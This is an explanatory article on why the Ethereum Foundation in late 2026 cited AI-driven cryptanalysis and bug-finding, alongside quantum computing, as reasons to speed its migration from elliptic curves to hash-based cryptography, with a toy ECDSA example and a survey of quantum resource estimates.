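# Why the Ethereum Foundation says AI, not quantum hardware, sets the pace of its cryptographic migration

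## What protects Ethereum today, and what could break it?

Ethereum is a public ledger, or blockchain, that thousands of computers keep in step without a central operator. It records who holds how much ether, the network's currency, and runs small programs (smart contracts) that hold and move money under fixed rules. To approve a payment, the computers check a digital signature rather than the payer's identity. If the signature is valid and the balance is large enough, the payment goes through and is final. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts blockchains, where a single forged signature can be enough for an irreversible theft, with traditional finance, which has several further safeguards.

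Ethereum's signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer would break, so the network's developers have been preparing a replacement. In November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, said that artificial intelligence had become the more urgent reason to complete the switch. Whether the Foundation is right depends on what the cryptography does and the different ways it could fail.

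### Keys and signatures

An Ethereum account starts from a private key, a random whole number of up to 78 digits. Software can easily compute a public key from it, which anyone may see. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. This works only if it is practically impossible to compute the private key from the public key.

An elliptic curve supplies such a step. One example is the equation y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Eighteen pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from 0 to 16 satisfy it. With an extra "zero" point, they form a set of 19, and a fixed rule for adding any two points always gives a point in the set. If G is the point (5, 1), adding G repeatedly gives 2G = (6, 3), 3G = (10, 6), 4G = (3, 1) and 5G = (9, 16), in no visible order.

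If the private key is 9, the public key is 9G = (7, 6). Computing it takes four operations: three doublings to reach 8G = (13, 7), then one addition of G. Finding the multiplier 9 from only G and (7, 6) is the discrete logarithm problem. On the toy curve, it can be solved by listing the multiples of G until (7, 6) appears. The curve behind Ethereum's accounts, secp256k1, has nearly 2^256 points. Computing a public key from a private key by doubling and adding still takes only a few hundred operations, but no computer could ever list all the multiples.

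A signature proves knowledge of the multiplier without revealing it. Software first shrinks a real message with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that is infeasible to reverse or to match with other data. This example skips that step and uses the number 4 as the message. The signer picks a fresh secret number, here 2, computes 2G = (6, 3) and keeps the first coordinate, 6, as the first half of the signature. The second half is (4 + 6 × 9) ÷ 2, where 9 is the secret multiplier and calculations now wrap around at 19, the number of points. The sum in brackets is 58, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. Dividing that 1 by 2 gives 10, because 2 × 10 = 20 also leaves a remainder of 1. The signature is the pair (6, 10).

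To check the signature, the checker divides 4 and 6 by 10, again wrapping at 19, and gets 8 and 12. Adding 8 times G to 12 times the public key means adding (13, 7) to (16, 4). The sum is (6, 3), whose first coordinate matches the 6 in the signature. The check doesn't require the private key, 9. This is a toy-size version of ECDSA, the scheme that ordinary Ethereum accounts use. Anyone who worked out the private key could produce signatures indistinguishable from the owner's.

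### Where Ethereum uses elliptic curves

*Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, a guide on the project's public website, lists four uses of cryptography, of which account signatures are the most familiar. If ECDSA failed, an attacker could compute private keys from public ones and empty the accounts they control. *Post-Quantum Ethereum*, by the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team, gives ordinary user accounts top priority, followed by the working keys of exchanges, custodians and bridges (services that carry assets between blockchains), and then the keys administrators use to upgrade smart contracts. A thief with an upgrade key could rewrite the rules under which a contract holds other people's money.

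Validators come last in that ranking. They lock up ether as a deposit and vote on which blocks of transactions join the ledger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they sign with a different scheme, BLS, on a curve named BLS12-381. BLS is useful because software can merge many signatures into one of 96 bytes. If BLS failed, an attacker could vote in other validators' names. A few stolen keys would mostly hurt their owners, since the protocol destroys part of the deposit of any validator who signs contradictory votes. An attacker with keys to a third of all deposits could stop the network from finalising blocks, and one with keys to two thirds could finalise blocks of their choosing. The foundation's team nonetheless expects stolen funds and impersonation rather than a rewriting of finalised history.

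Much of Ethereum's traffic now runs on rollups, separate networks that process transactions cheaply and post a record of them to the main ledger. A KZG commitment is a short elliptic-curve value that ties its author to one large block of this data, so a computer can check small pieces without downloading the whole block. If KZG were broken, an attacker could make false pieces pass the check. Computers on the network might then accept missing or incorrect data, and a rollup's users could lose the means to prove what they own.

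KZG also has a weakness that signatures lack. It depends on a secret number that nobody is supposed to know, which many volunteers jointly generated in a public ceremony. According to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, the setup is secure if at least one honest volunteer discarded their share, even against a later quantum computer. The claim about quantum computers is hard to accept, though the rest is sound. The ceremony's public output includes a known point multiplied by the secret, so anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can recover the secret. Solving it once would allow any number of forgeries. Babbush and colleagues warn of this general kind of attack, in which a quantum computer runs once and produces an exploit that ordinary computers can reuse.

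The remaining use is in applications. A SNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it can hide the inputs. Some rollups send Ethereum these proofs instead of having it repeat their computations, and privacy tools use them to show that a payment is legitimate without revealing who made it. Many of the contracts that check these proofs rely on an older curve, BN254, which was the only curve of the necessary type that Ethereum supported for smart contracts until an upgrade in 2025 (Sanso, 2025, *CVE-2025-30147*). If BN254 failed, an attacker could, without the victims' keys, forge a convincing proof of a false statement, for example that a rollup owes them a withdrawal, and the contract would pay. The damage would be limited to the applications that use the curve and whatever depends on them.

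### The cost of a direct attack

For a well-chosen curve, the best general attack with a published step count takes roughly the square root of the number of points. That is four or five steps on the toy curve and about 2^128 on a 256-bit curve, the figure that cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* gives for secp256k1. The figure for the validators' curve is almost the same despite its name, because the set of points that matters has a size of 255 bits.

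2^128 is about 340 followed by 36 zeros. The largest supercomputers do roughly a billion billion simple arithmetic operations every second, and a step on the curve takes far more computation than one such operation. Even a machine that took a billion billion steps every second would need about 11 trillion years to take 2^128 steps, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in bits of security, where n bits means about 2^n steps, so each bit lost halves the work. Ethereum's account curve offers about 128 bits. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, has suggested that an attack would still be beyond any state at 100 bits, that a state might manage one at 80 bits, and that a large cluster of graphics processors would be enough at about 60 bits (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within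 Months*, 2026).

The 128-bit figure has never been proven. It is based on the best published attack, and there is some reason to suspect that a better unpublished one exists. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not say which systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed, mainly because the agency told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones. That instruction covers secp256k1. The agency also listed pairing-based cryptography, which covers Ethereum's other three uses.

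Valsorda's reading is an inference, and not everyone shares it. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the NSA already preferred the same larger curves in its earlier guidance, so the list would probably look the same even without a new attack. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists but see "no immediate threat", according to a press report in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) repeats, as speculation, a rumour that a new method cuts a 256-bit curve to about 85 bits.

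In late October, a group in Bochum released a preprint describing a method that is faster than square-root attacks on sufficiently large curves. kjfriedo notes in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that the preprint gives no concrete cost at 256 bits, and that nobody has publicly recovered a private key. For now, 2^128 remains the best public estimate of the work needed to break a 256-bit curve, though it deserves less confidence than it did a few months ago.

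### Quantum computers, new mathematics and bugs

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently on a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. Its running time grows so slowly with key size that a bigger curve would add little protection. The algorithm would also work against all four of Ethereum's uses, since each depends on the same problem being hard. The attack isn't yet practical because quantum hardware is still far below the necessary scale. Outsiders can at least follow hardware progress, because laboratories report the size and error rates of their machines.

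A classical attack would run on ordinary computers. A person or an AI system would have to find a faster way to solve the discrete logarithm problem, and anyone who learned the method could then rent the machines to use it. There might be no warning, because a mathematical result can be kept secret for months. The discovery could also be partial. A method that cut the curves' security from 128 bits to 110 would alarm cryptographers but leave every account safe for the time being, though a few more improvements of that size would put accounts at risk. A method might also work only on curves with some special structure, so it could break BN254 without breaking ECDSA.

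Both of these are failures of the mathematics, but software can also fail while the mathematics stays intact. Sanso describes a case from March 2025 involving Besu, one of several independent programs, known as clients, that operators use to run Ethereum. Before a client calculates with a BN254 point, it has to confirm that the point lies on the curve and belongs to the right subset of points. Besu made only the second check. Someone could therefore have crafted a point that Besu accepted and the other clients rejected, and the network's computers might have disagreed about which blocks were valid.

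The bug did not make discrete logarithms any easier to solve. Besu's developers acknowledged and fixed it on the day they heard of it, and the other clients did not have it. A new software release was enough, and no user had to change keys. If the curve itself failed, a patch would not help, and every account, validator and contract that relied on it would have to move to something else. Such a move helps against quantum computers and new mathematics on curves, but not against bugs, and it adds a great deal of new code. The Ethereum Foundation's team makes the same point when it warns that rushing out immature cryptography "can introduce more risk than it removes".

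### Why a used account is more exposed

An Ethereum address is 160 bits of a hash of the account's public key. An account that has only ever received ether reveals its address but not its public key, which an attacker would need even if they could solve the discrete logarithm problem.

An account's first outgoing transaction reveals its public key. The transaction carries a signature, and with ECDSA anyone can run the signature check backwards to compute the public key from the signature and the message. In the toy example, anyone can recover the public key (7, 6) from the signature (6, 10), the message 4 and one extra bit that identifies which of the two points with first coordinate 6 was used. Ethereum's computers do this with every ordinary transaction to establish who sent it. The signature stays in the public ledger permanently, so the public key in effect does too.

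The owner of an ordinary account cannot change its key and keep the same address, because the address is derived from the key. The current remedy is to move the assets to a new address, whose public key stays hidden until the first payment from it. That payment reveals the key shortly before the ledger records the transaction, and Babbush and colleagues expect the faster quantum computer designs to be able to exploit this gap on some blockchains. Payments already made are not at risk. Someone who broke a key in 2035 could take whatever the account still held, but could not reverse a payment its owner made in 2026.

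Hiding a public key behind a hash function helps because quantum computers are much less effective against hashes. Shor's algorithm exploits the structure that lets points on the elliptic curve be added together, and a good hash function has nothing comparable. An attacker would have to use Grover's algorithm, a general search method that takes about the square root of the number of tries an ordinary search would need. According to *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, finding a key to match a given 160-bit address would drop from 2^160 tries to 2^80.

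Drake's scale, on which 80 bits sounds uncomfortable, is for ordinary computers. One participant in the thread was not worried, because each step on a quantum computer is likely to be much slower, and another cited work suggesting that the practical gain from Grover's algorithm is small. The search also benefits little from being split among many machines, the usual way to attack a problem of that size. A longer fingerprint restores the margin where more is needed, which is a large part of the case for building Ethereum's next signatures from hash functions.

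### What the Ethereum Foundation can and cannot decide

The foundation employs researchers, funds outside work and brings together the client teams, which write Ethereum's software. It formed a post-quantum team in January 2026, has offered a $1 million prize for research on hash-based cryptography, and is spending $20 million on mathematically verifying critical code. More than ten client teams join its weekly tests of post-quantum designs.

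The Ethereum Foundation describes itself as a steward, neither Ethereum itself nor a central authority within it. It does not run the network or set the direction of the protocol. Developers from the client teams decide on upgrades in open meetings, the best known of which is All Core Devs. Most upgrades to the rules are hard forks, which take effect only if the people who run the network's computers install the new software. The foundation cautions that its own roadmap reflects rough agreement among some of its staff and may change. If it declares a threat urgent, it can redirect its own people and money immediately, but it still has to persuade everyone else.

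## What did the Ethereum Foundation say in November 2026?

On 23 November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation published a blog post by Kev Wedderburn, *PQAI #0: Preparing Ethereum for a post-quantum, post-AI world*. The foundation uses "PQAI" (post-quantum, post-AI) to describe an Ethereum that could withstand both quantum computers and AI-enabled attacks. Wedderburn argued that AI had become the more urgent risk, and that hardening the protocol was now the foundation's highest priority. In September, the foundation's published plan still gave quantum computers as the only reason to replace elliptic curves.

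### The argument

Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an AI-written summary that the news site says it checked against the foundation's post, attributes the foundation's change of view to two developments. AI models had begun to find vulnerabilities in software already in use, and they had started to contribute to advanced mathematics. The main example of the mathematical work was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof appeared in the same month as the post.

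The evidence about bugs concerns Ethereum's software, while the evidence about mathematics concerns the elliptic curves it uses. The evidence about bugs is more direct, because Ethereum runs on production software and models that find flaws in other programs can presumably find them in Ethereum's.

The Riemann proof is indirect evidence, since it gives nobody a way to compute a private key from a public one. It matters because confidence in elliptic curves rests largely on the fact that mathematicians have searched for decades and nobody has published a practical attack on a 256-bit curve. Attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis had failed for much longer, until AI helped to prove it. Past failure is therefore a weaker guide than it was to what researchers will find in the next few years. How far this applies to elliptic curves is a separate mathematical question.

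Basis Desk reports that progress in AI led researchers to treat "cryptographic obsolescence as an accelerated threat". This wording doesn't explicitly rank AI against quantum hardware. It is also the site's paraphrase, so it doesn't show that the foundation declared elliptic curves obsolete.

### What the foundation proposed to do

The foundation plans to replace elliptic curves with hash-based cryptography in three places: validators' signatures, users' accounts, and the commitments that tie rollups to their data. Ethereum's security already depends on hash functions. According to Basis Desk, developers said in the post that hash-based signatures would therefore add no untested assumption.

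The list leaves out the fourth use of elliptic curves on Ethereum, the applications that check SNARKs on the curve BN254. Those checks are in smart contracts that outside developers wrote, so new signatures for accounts and validators would not fix them. Basis Desk does mention that smart contracts, shared wallets, staking pools and tools that depend on BLS signatures will need an overhaul.

The foundation also doubled its protocol security team to manage the risks of moving quickly. This is the part of the response that fits the evidence about bugs, since attackers can use the same AI models that worry the foundation to find bugs in the migration's new code. More reviewers would be useful even if elliptic curves stayed safe for another fifty years.

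The developers said the change was more complex than the Merge, the September 2022 upgrade in which Ethereum replaced mining with validators' deposits. They had begun early specifications and were testing a first experimental network for the consensus layer, the part of Ethereum in which validators vote. Hash-based signatures are larger than the present ones, so the developers also have to check that validators run on home computers can keep up. They expected to postpone other scheduled features to free staff for the work.

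Foundation researchers published a second post, *PQAI #1*, a day later. It recommended Keccak-256, a hash function that Ethereum already uses, as the basis for the new cryptography. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that they want a margin so wide that breaking the hash "would require completely new cryptanalysis". The researchers evidently had mathematical progress in mind as well as quantum hardware. Danga still calls the project a "post-quantum upgrade" in the headline, and press coverage that uses this older name can easily hide the change in the foundation's reasoning.

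### January to September: a plan for quantum computers

The foundation formed its post-quantum team in January 2026. The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026) describes a programme of new governance processes, live test networks and $2 million in research prizes. Part of the prize money was for strengthening hash-based cryptography, so the foundation already favoured that approach ten months before Wedderburn's post.

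Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, said the team followed "years of quiet R&D". Asked in effect why the foundation needed a dedicated team now, he said that "timelines are accelerating", meaning those for quantum computers, DL News reported. Google had released research the previous October that it said brought quantum computing much closer to real-world use, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had warned about quantum computers in November 2025. Many people still thought the threat to blockchains was a decade away.

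In March the foundation gathered its post-quantum work on a public website. According to yyctrader, in *Ethereum Foundation Launches Post-Quantum Research Hub*, the research went back to experiments in 2018 with merging signatures using STARKs, a type of proof that relies on hash functions. The foundation's team wrote on the site, "We do not believe a cryptographically relevant quantum computer is imminent." They wanted to start anyway because a global network with no central operator needs years to coordinate, build and verify such a change. They aimed to finish in 2029.

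That argument is about lead time and holds even without a confident forecast. If a migration takes three years and the warning might come only one year ahead, developers have to start before the warning. The same reasoning applies, perhaps more strongly, to a mathematical breakthrough, which might come with no warning at all. In March, though, the foundation applied this reasoning only to quantum computers.

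Ethereum's official pages for the public took the same position in a more reassuring tone. *A more secure Ethereum* said preparation was under way "years ahead of any credible quantum threat". In September, *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* still told users that their funds were safe and that wallet software would guide them through a future migration.

On 7 September, the Ethereum Foundation's protocol staff made the plan firmer in *EF Protocol* (2026), setting a target of December 2029 for making accounts, validators and rollup data resistant to quantum computers. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft had independently chosen 2029 for their own migrations. About 60 researchers and engineers had helped to settle the priorities, and they did not mention AI as a threat.

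The staff based the date on a planning assumption that "Q-day", when a quantum computer can first break the public-key cryptography in use, could come as early as 2030. They called this "a deliberately aggressive assumption" and acknowledged that most credible estimates put Q-day later, and that it might never happen. Since nobody at Ethereum controls when Q-day comes, they preferred a fixed target to waiting for certainty. They would treat the deadline as non-negotiable until at least January 2027, when outside experts would help them reassess progress in quantum computing.

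Readers can use the September post to judge how much of a change the phrase "highest priority" marked in November. In the second quarter of 2026, the protocol staff had ranked their work in four tiers and put post-quantum cryptography in the lowest, as one of five long-term research areas. Their new ranking, for the period after the Glamsterdam upgrade due in December, put the components needed for a basic post-quantum Ethereum in the second tier, directly below keeping the live network safe. The third tier was mostly for speeding up the rest of the post-quantum work.

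Post-quantum security had already been a "top strategic priority" in January and second only to day-to-day safety in September, so its promotion in November was a small step. Wedderburn's reason for the promotion and the plan to postpone features already scheduled were much newer. In September, the staff had mainly said that they had little appetite for adding new features to the consensus layer.

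### The October warnings

People close to the foundation raised the danger from AI before it appeared in the foundation's plans. In October, Drake warned that AI-driven mathematics might break Ethereum's signatures before quantum computers could. He urged holders to calmly move their funds to addresses they had never used for a payment.

Such an address keeps its public key hidden until the owner first pays from it. The move does not help validators, whose public keys the network needs to check their votes, or anyone whose money is in a contract with a bug.

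Buterin gave a similar warning in a post on the social network X on 8 October. He was particularly concerned about lattice-based cryptography, according to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Lattice-based cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows a fast way to solve those problems on a quantum computer, which is why lattices are a leading replacement for elliptic curves. They are the basis of ML-DSA, a US government standard for digital signatures, and of fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. Buterin argued that AI-assisted research could uncover weaknesses in lattices that human researchers had missed.

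His warning affects the choice of replacement as well as the timetable. Ethereum could reasonably move from elliptic curves to lattices if quantum computers were the only threat. But lattices, like elliptic curves, have rich mathematical structure that a clever attack might exploit, and faster mathematical discovery would make such an attack more likely. Hash functions are designed to have little of that structure. The foundation had already chosen them, and the fear of AI gave it a stronger reason to keep them.

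Buterin was also warier than Drake about moving money. He recommended that people reduce their exposure to cryptography that might prove weak, but cautioned holders of ether and other currencies against rushing to transfer funds between wallets. Drake had also asked for calm, so they differed mostly in emphasis. Buterin's caution is easy to defend because a payment to the wrong address is final, and a general alarm would help fraudsters who offer fake migration tools. There was no public case of anyone computing a private key from a public one on Ethereum's curve, so a botched transfer was probably the more immediate danger for most holders in October.

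Drake and Buterin gave these warnings the month before the Riemann proof appeared, so their concern cannot have depended on it. The proof gave the foundation a famous example to illustrate that concern.

### Ethlabs and the talks in Mumbai

In mid-November, Ethlabs, another organisation that works on Ethereum's protocol, made a similar argument. It urged developers to make defences against both quantum computing and AI the network's main security priority for 2027, under the name pqai27. According to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026), Ethlabs argued that defences designed only for quantum computers would address just part of the risk, because AI could speed up cryptanalysis and weaknesses in software were a separate danger. The two kinds of evidence Wedderburn gave ten days later followed the same division between cryptanalysis and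 software.

Researcher Barnabé Monnot described the proposal as Ethlabs' own position and said those involved had not yet agreed on its place among the network's priorities for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026).

Basis Desk reports more agreement at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, in Mumbai. Researchers and client developers there agreed to speed up work on the network's defences, and the foundation's announcement followed from those discussions. The two reports are compatible, because people can agree to go faster without agreeing on a 2027 finish or on which other features to give up. Basis Desk expected the client teams to discuss which features to give up in the remaining All Core Devs meetings of 2026.

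Wedderburn's statement of priority did not bind the client teams. In Mumbai they had supported the general direction, but as of 23 November they had not yet decided what to remove from the coming upgrades.

### No probability and no date for a break

Basis Desk's account of Wedderburn's post gives no estimate of how likely AI is to break an elliptic curve or when that might happen. It also mentions no existing attack on the curves behind Ethereum's accounts and validators. The dates it gives are for finishing the migration. The foundation's internal deadline is 2029, and Drake had proposed December 2028.

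For quantum computers, the foundation had given a planning assumption of Q-day in 2030. Anyone who thought that was too early or too late could say so and work out what it meant for the deadline. The reported case about AI includes no such estimate. Even a reader who accepts that models are finding bugs and proving famous theorems can't tell whether the foundation thinks the chance of a broken curve by 2029 is 1% or 50%.

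The protocol staff set the 2029 deadline in September with Q-day in mind. In November the foundation kept that date but changed its account of the most urgent threat. A date chosen to beat a quantum computer in 2030 would be right for AI only by coincidence, so the foundation more likely kept it for practical reasons. The staff had already called the September schedule "quite aggressive", and there may have been little room to promise anything sooner. If so, the AI argument mainly affects how much other work Ethereum gives up to meet the deadline.

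The foundation made the date subject to a formal review in January 2027. In September, its staff had planned to reassess quantum progress that January. Specialists in quantum hardware can say little about the chance of a mathematical breakthrough that would let ordinary computers break the cryptography. To take Wedderburn's ranking into account, the foundation would also need to include cryptanalysts and people who know what the strongest AI models can do.

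Drake gave a more specific timeframe on 2 December, when he said that AI could expose non-quantum weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months. EconoTimes added that the result then under discussion was not practical. "Weaknesses" could include a partial attack that left every account safe. The foundation's own December warning was narrower and concerned BN254, the curve that its three-part plan had left for applications to handle.

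## How close are quantum computers to breaking elliptic curves?

No quantum computer can break a 256-bit elliptic curve yet. Machines in service have about 100 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The latest published designs for a machine that could compute an Ethereum private key need roughly 20,000 to 500,000 qubits, compared with about 9 million in an estimate from 2023. Researchers lowered that number without building new machines, by finding more efficient ways to run Shor's algorithm and correct errors, and in some cases also by making more optimistic assumptions about future hardware.

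### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped ion (an electrically charged atom). Physical qubits are unreliable. An operation fails about once in a thousand tries on good hardware, or once in ten thousand in the best laboratory results.

Shor's algorithm needs a far lower error rate than that. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) takes as its baseline a computation with 1,457 qubits and about 39 million resource-intensive steps. Any qubit can fail at any step, so there are about 57 billion chances for an error to spoil the result. The error rate per qubit per step therefore has to be well below one in 57 billion.

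Error correction makes this possible by spreading the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks groups of physical qubits against each other, which exposes errors without disturbing the stored information. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, and less reliable if it is above. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, explains that error correction also slows the computation, because each logical operation takes many physical cycles.

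### The latest estimates

In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated that a superconducting quantum computer could break secp256k1, the curve behind Ethereum's accounts, in about 20 minutes. The journal PRX Quantum published the estimate in August after peer review.

The quantum computing company IonQ followed in September with a design for trapped ions (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026, *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*). In October the French company Alice & Bob published a design for "cat" qubits, superconducting circuits that largely suppress one of the two main types of error (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*).

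| Estimate for secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues (Google) | 1,200 or 1,450 at most | fewer than 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Häner and colleagues (IonQ) | about 1,450 | 19,397 | 25.7 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues (Alice & Bob) | 1,462 | about 29,600 | about 1 hour |

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from Caltech and the company Oratomic, gives an even lower minimum number of qubits. Its design needs about 26,000 atoms to break P-256, another 256-bit curve, in a few days.

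The three designs in the table need similar numbers of logical qubits but very different numbers of physical ones. Google's uses roughly 400 physical qubits per logical qubit, Alice & Bob's about 20 and IonQ's about 13. The two smaller designs use denser error-correcting codes and assume hardware that is harder to build, so the drop from 500,000 to 20,000 between March and September doesn't mean the attack became 25 times easier.

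IonQ's figures depend heavily on an assumed error rate of one in 10,000 for two-qubit operations. Researchers at a company that IonQ now owns have achieved that rate, but on only two ions. *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026), an independent analysis, applies IonQ's formula to an error rate 1.5 times as high. The chance that the machine's memory fails during a run then rises from 23% to as much as 89%. Even at the assumed rate, an attempt succeeds 41% to 63% of the time, so breaking a key would take about six to nine weeks on average.

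Pappalardo and colleagues assume that bit-flips, one type of error, never happen during the computation. For their main example, an RSA key, a qubit would have to go about 100 years between bit-flips. They acknowledge that even the two months needed for a much smaller test problem is far longer than any interval measured so far. They call their elliptic-curve figures rough upper bounds because they worked out only the RSA case in full.

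Google's estimate uses the most cautious hardware assumptions. It requires connections only between neighbouring qubits on a flat chip and an error rate of one in a thousand, which is consistent with processors Google has demonstrated. The estimate may still be too low. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that an earlier Google estimate for RSA assumed a chip with no defective qubits, and the elliptic-curve estimate uses a similar layout.

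A quantum computer's speed matters less on Ethereum than on some other blockchains. A Google-style machine could do half of the computation in advance and then find a private key 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might find the key before the payment is recorded. Ethereum takes about 12 seconds, which is too little time for that machine to find the key. The first quantum thieves on Ethereum would probably target accounts whose public keys are already in the ledger, and even a machine that needs weeks for each key could attack those accounts.

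None of the figures in the table applies to the curves that validators and SNARK checks use. The most efficient circuits rely on the special form of the prime used in secp256k1, and a version for general primes of the same size needs about 45% more of the most resource-intensive operations.

### How far the requirement has fallen

Logical resource requirements are the easiest to compare over time, because they don't depend on the type of hardware. Researchers usually give them as the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates, elementary operations that largely determine the running time. In 2017 a standard estimate for a 256-bit curve was 2,330 logical qubits and about 130 billion Toffoli gates. By September 2026 IonQ's researchers had reduced this to 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million gates, a more than 3,000-fold drop in the number of gates in nine years.

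Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that the physical resources needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, measured as qubits multiplied by days, fell about 100,000-fold in fifteen years. They attribute this to better algorithms, error correction and hardware designs. Elliptic curves received less attention for most of that time, and Babbush and colleagues suggest that further reductions may therefore be possible.

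The requirement fell again in late November. Guang and colleagues divided the work into many shorter runs, so that the largest was 3.87 times smaller than in their baseline from the IonQ paper. The total work was 8.79 times greater, but shorter runs leave less time for errors, so they could suit an early, imperfect machine.

### Did AI help to reduce the cost?

At least one source credits AI with part of the progress. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to improve a quantum circuit that adds two points on the elliptic curve secp256k1. Point addition accounts for most of the quantum resources the attack needs. A program checked each entry on thousands of test inputs and scored it by multiplying its number of logical qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation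 is a co-author of the paper.

By 26 July, participants had reduced the score by 86%. The reduction was large partly because the organisers' starting circuit scored more than three times as high as Google's. The winning circuit scored about half as high as Google's, though Long and colleagues caution that the two teams counted resources differently.

It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) write in a companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, that human research "remained essential" and that they can't isolate the agents' contribution from their record. The basic method came from earlier published work by people. Still, the competition shows that AI agents can help with this kind of problem, where a computer can quickly check and score every attempt. Guang and colleagues then used a circuit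 from the competition's leaderboard in their November result.

Babbush and colleagues say AI has also sped up the search for better error-correcting codes. Progress in AI therefore makes the quantum threat more urgent, even if AI never produces an attack that runs on ordinary computers.

### The machines of late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120 (Heffernan, 2026, *Quantum Computing in November 2026*). Google's Willow has 105 (Physics World, *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*). To build its own design, Google would need nearly 5,000 times as many qubits as Willow has. IonQ's current commercial machines have about 100 qubits, and it would need about 200 times as many for its design.

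Those ratios understate the difficulty, because the larger machine would also have to keep its error rate low across every qubit for the whole computation. *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) reports some progress, an error-corrected addition on real hardware with errors below the threshold, but an attack would need tens of millions of Toffoli gates in a single run.

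IonQ has the most ambitious plan of these companies. It aims for 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and 20,000 in 2028, about the size of the machine in its paper. IBM and Quantinuum plan error-corrected machines for 2029.

There are good reasons to doubt IonQ's dates. In September it was taking orders for a 256-qubit system but had not disclosed how many of those qubits had worked together, according to eWeek's *IonQ Superion 256 Brings 256-Qubit Quantum Hardware to the Data Center*. It promises a logical error rate below one in 10 million in 2028 but does not explain exactly what that figure measures. The memory in its attack design needs an error rate of about one in 100 billion per cycle. IonQ also sells both quantum computers and protection against them, so it benefits if customers expect quantum computers to break elliptic curves soon.

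### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can follow companies' roadmaps and small public demonstrations, as well as the size and error rates of current machines. For example, *Avances en el descifrado con hardware público de claves de criptografía* (Alvy, April 2026) describes how public quantum hardware broke toy-sized elliptic-curve keys.

These demonstrations may give little warning of a real attack. Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing advances in jumps, when engineers overcome an obstacle to building larger machines. If engineers overcame the last major obstacle before anyone broke a 32-bit key, a 256-bit key might be broken soon afterwards. The researchers also expect companies and governments to become more secretive as they get closer to building a machine capable of this, and think the first sign of one could be thefts on a blockchain.

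Progress on algorithms is even harder to follow. In mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google found a way to run the elliptic-curve attack with about a tenth of the computing resources, but the public learned of it only in March 2026. Even then, his team withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they existed. Gidney recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) how the French researcher André Schrottenloher worked out similar circuits from Google's earlier papers within about two months.

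Gidney concluded that withholding the circuits had achieved little. For anyone planning a migration, the delay before March is more worrying, because for most of a year the public estimate of the resources the attack would need was about ten times too high, and only a few people knew.

### Forecasts and official deadlines

Few experts give precise odds. In June, Gidney put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer "within years" between 10% and 50%, and argued that this was high enough for security staff to act on. Long and colleagues cite a forecast that a quantum computer will be able to break a 256-bit curve sometime between 2027 and 2033, under stated assumptions about hardware and error correction.

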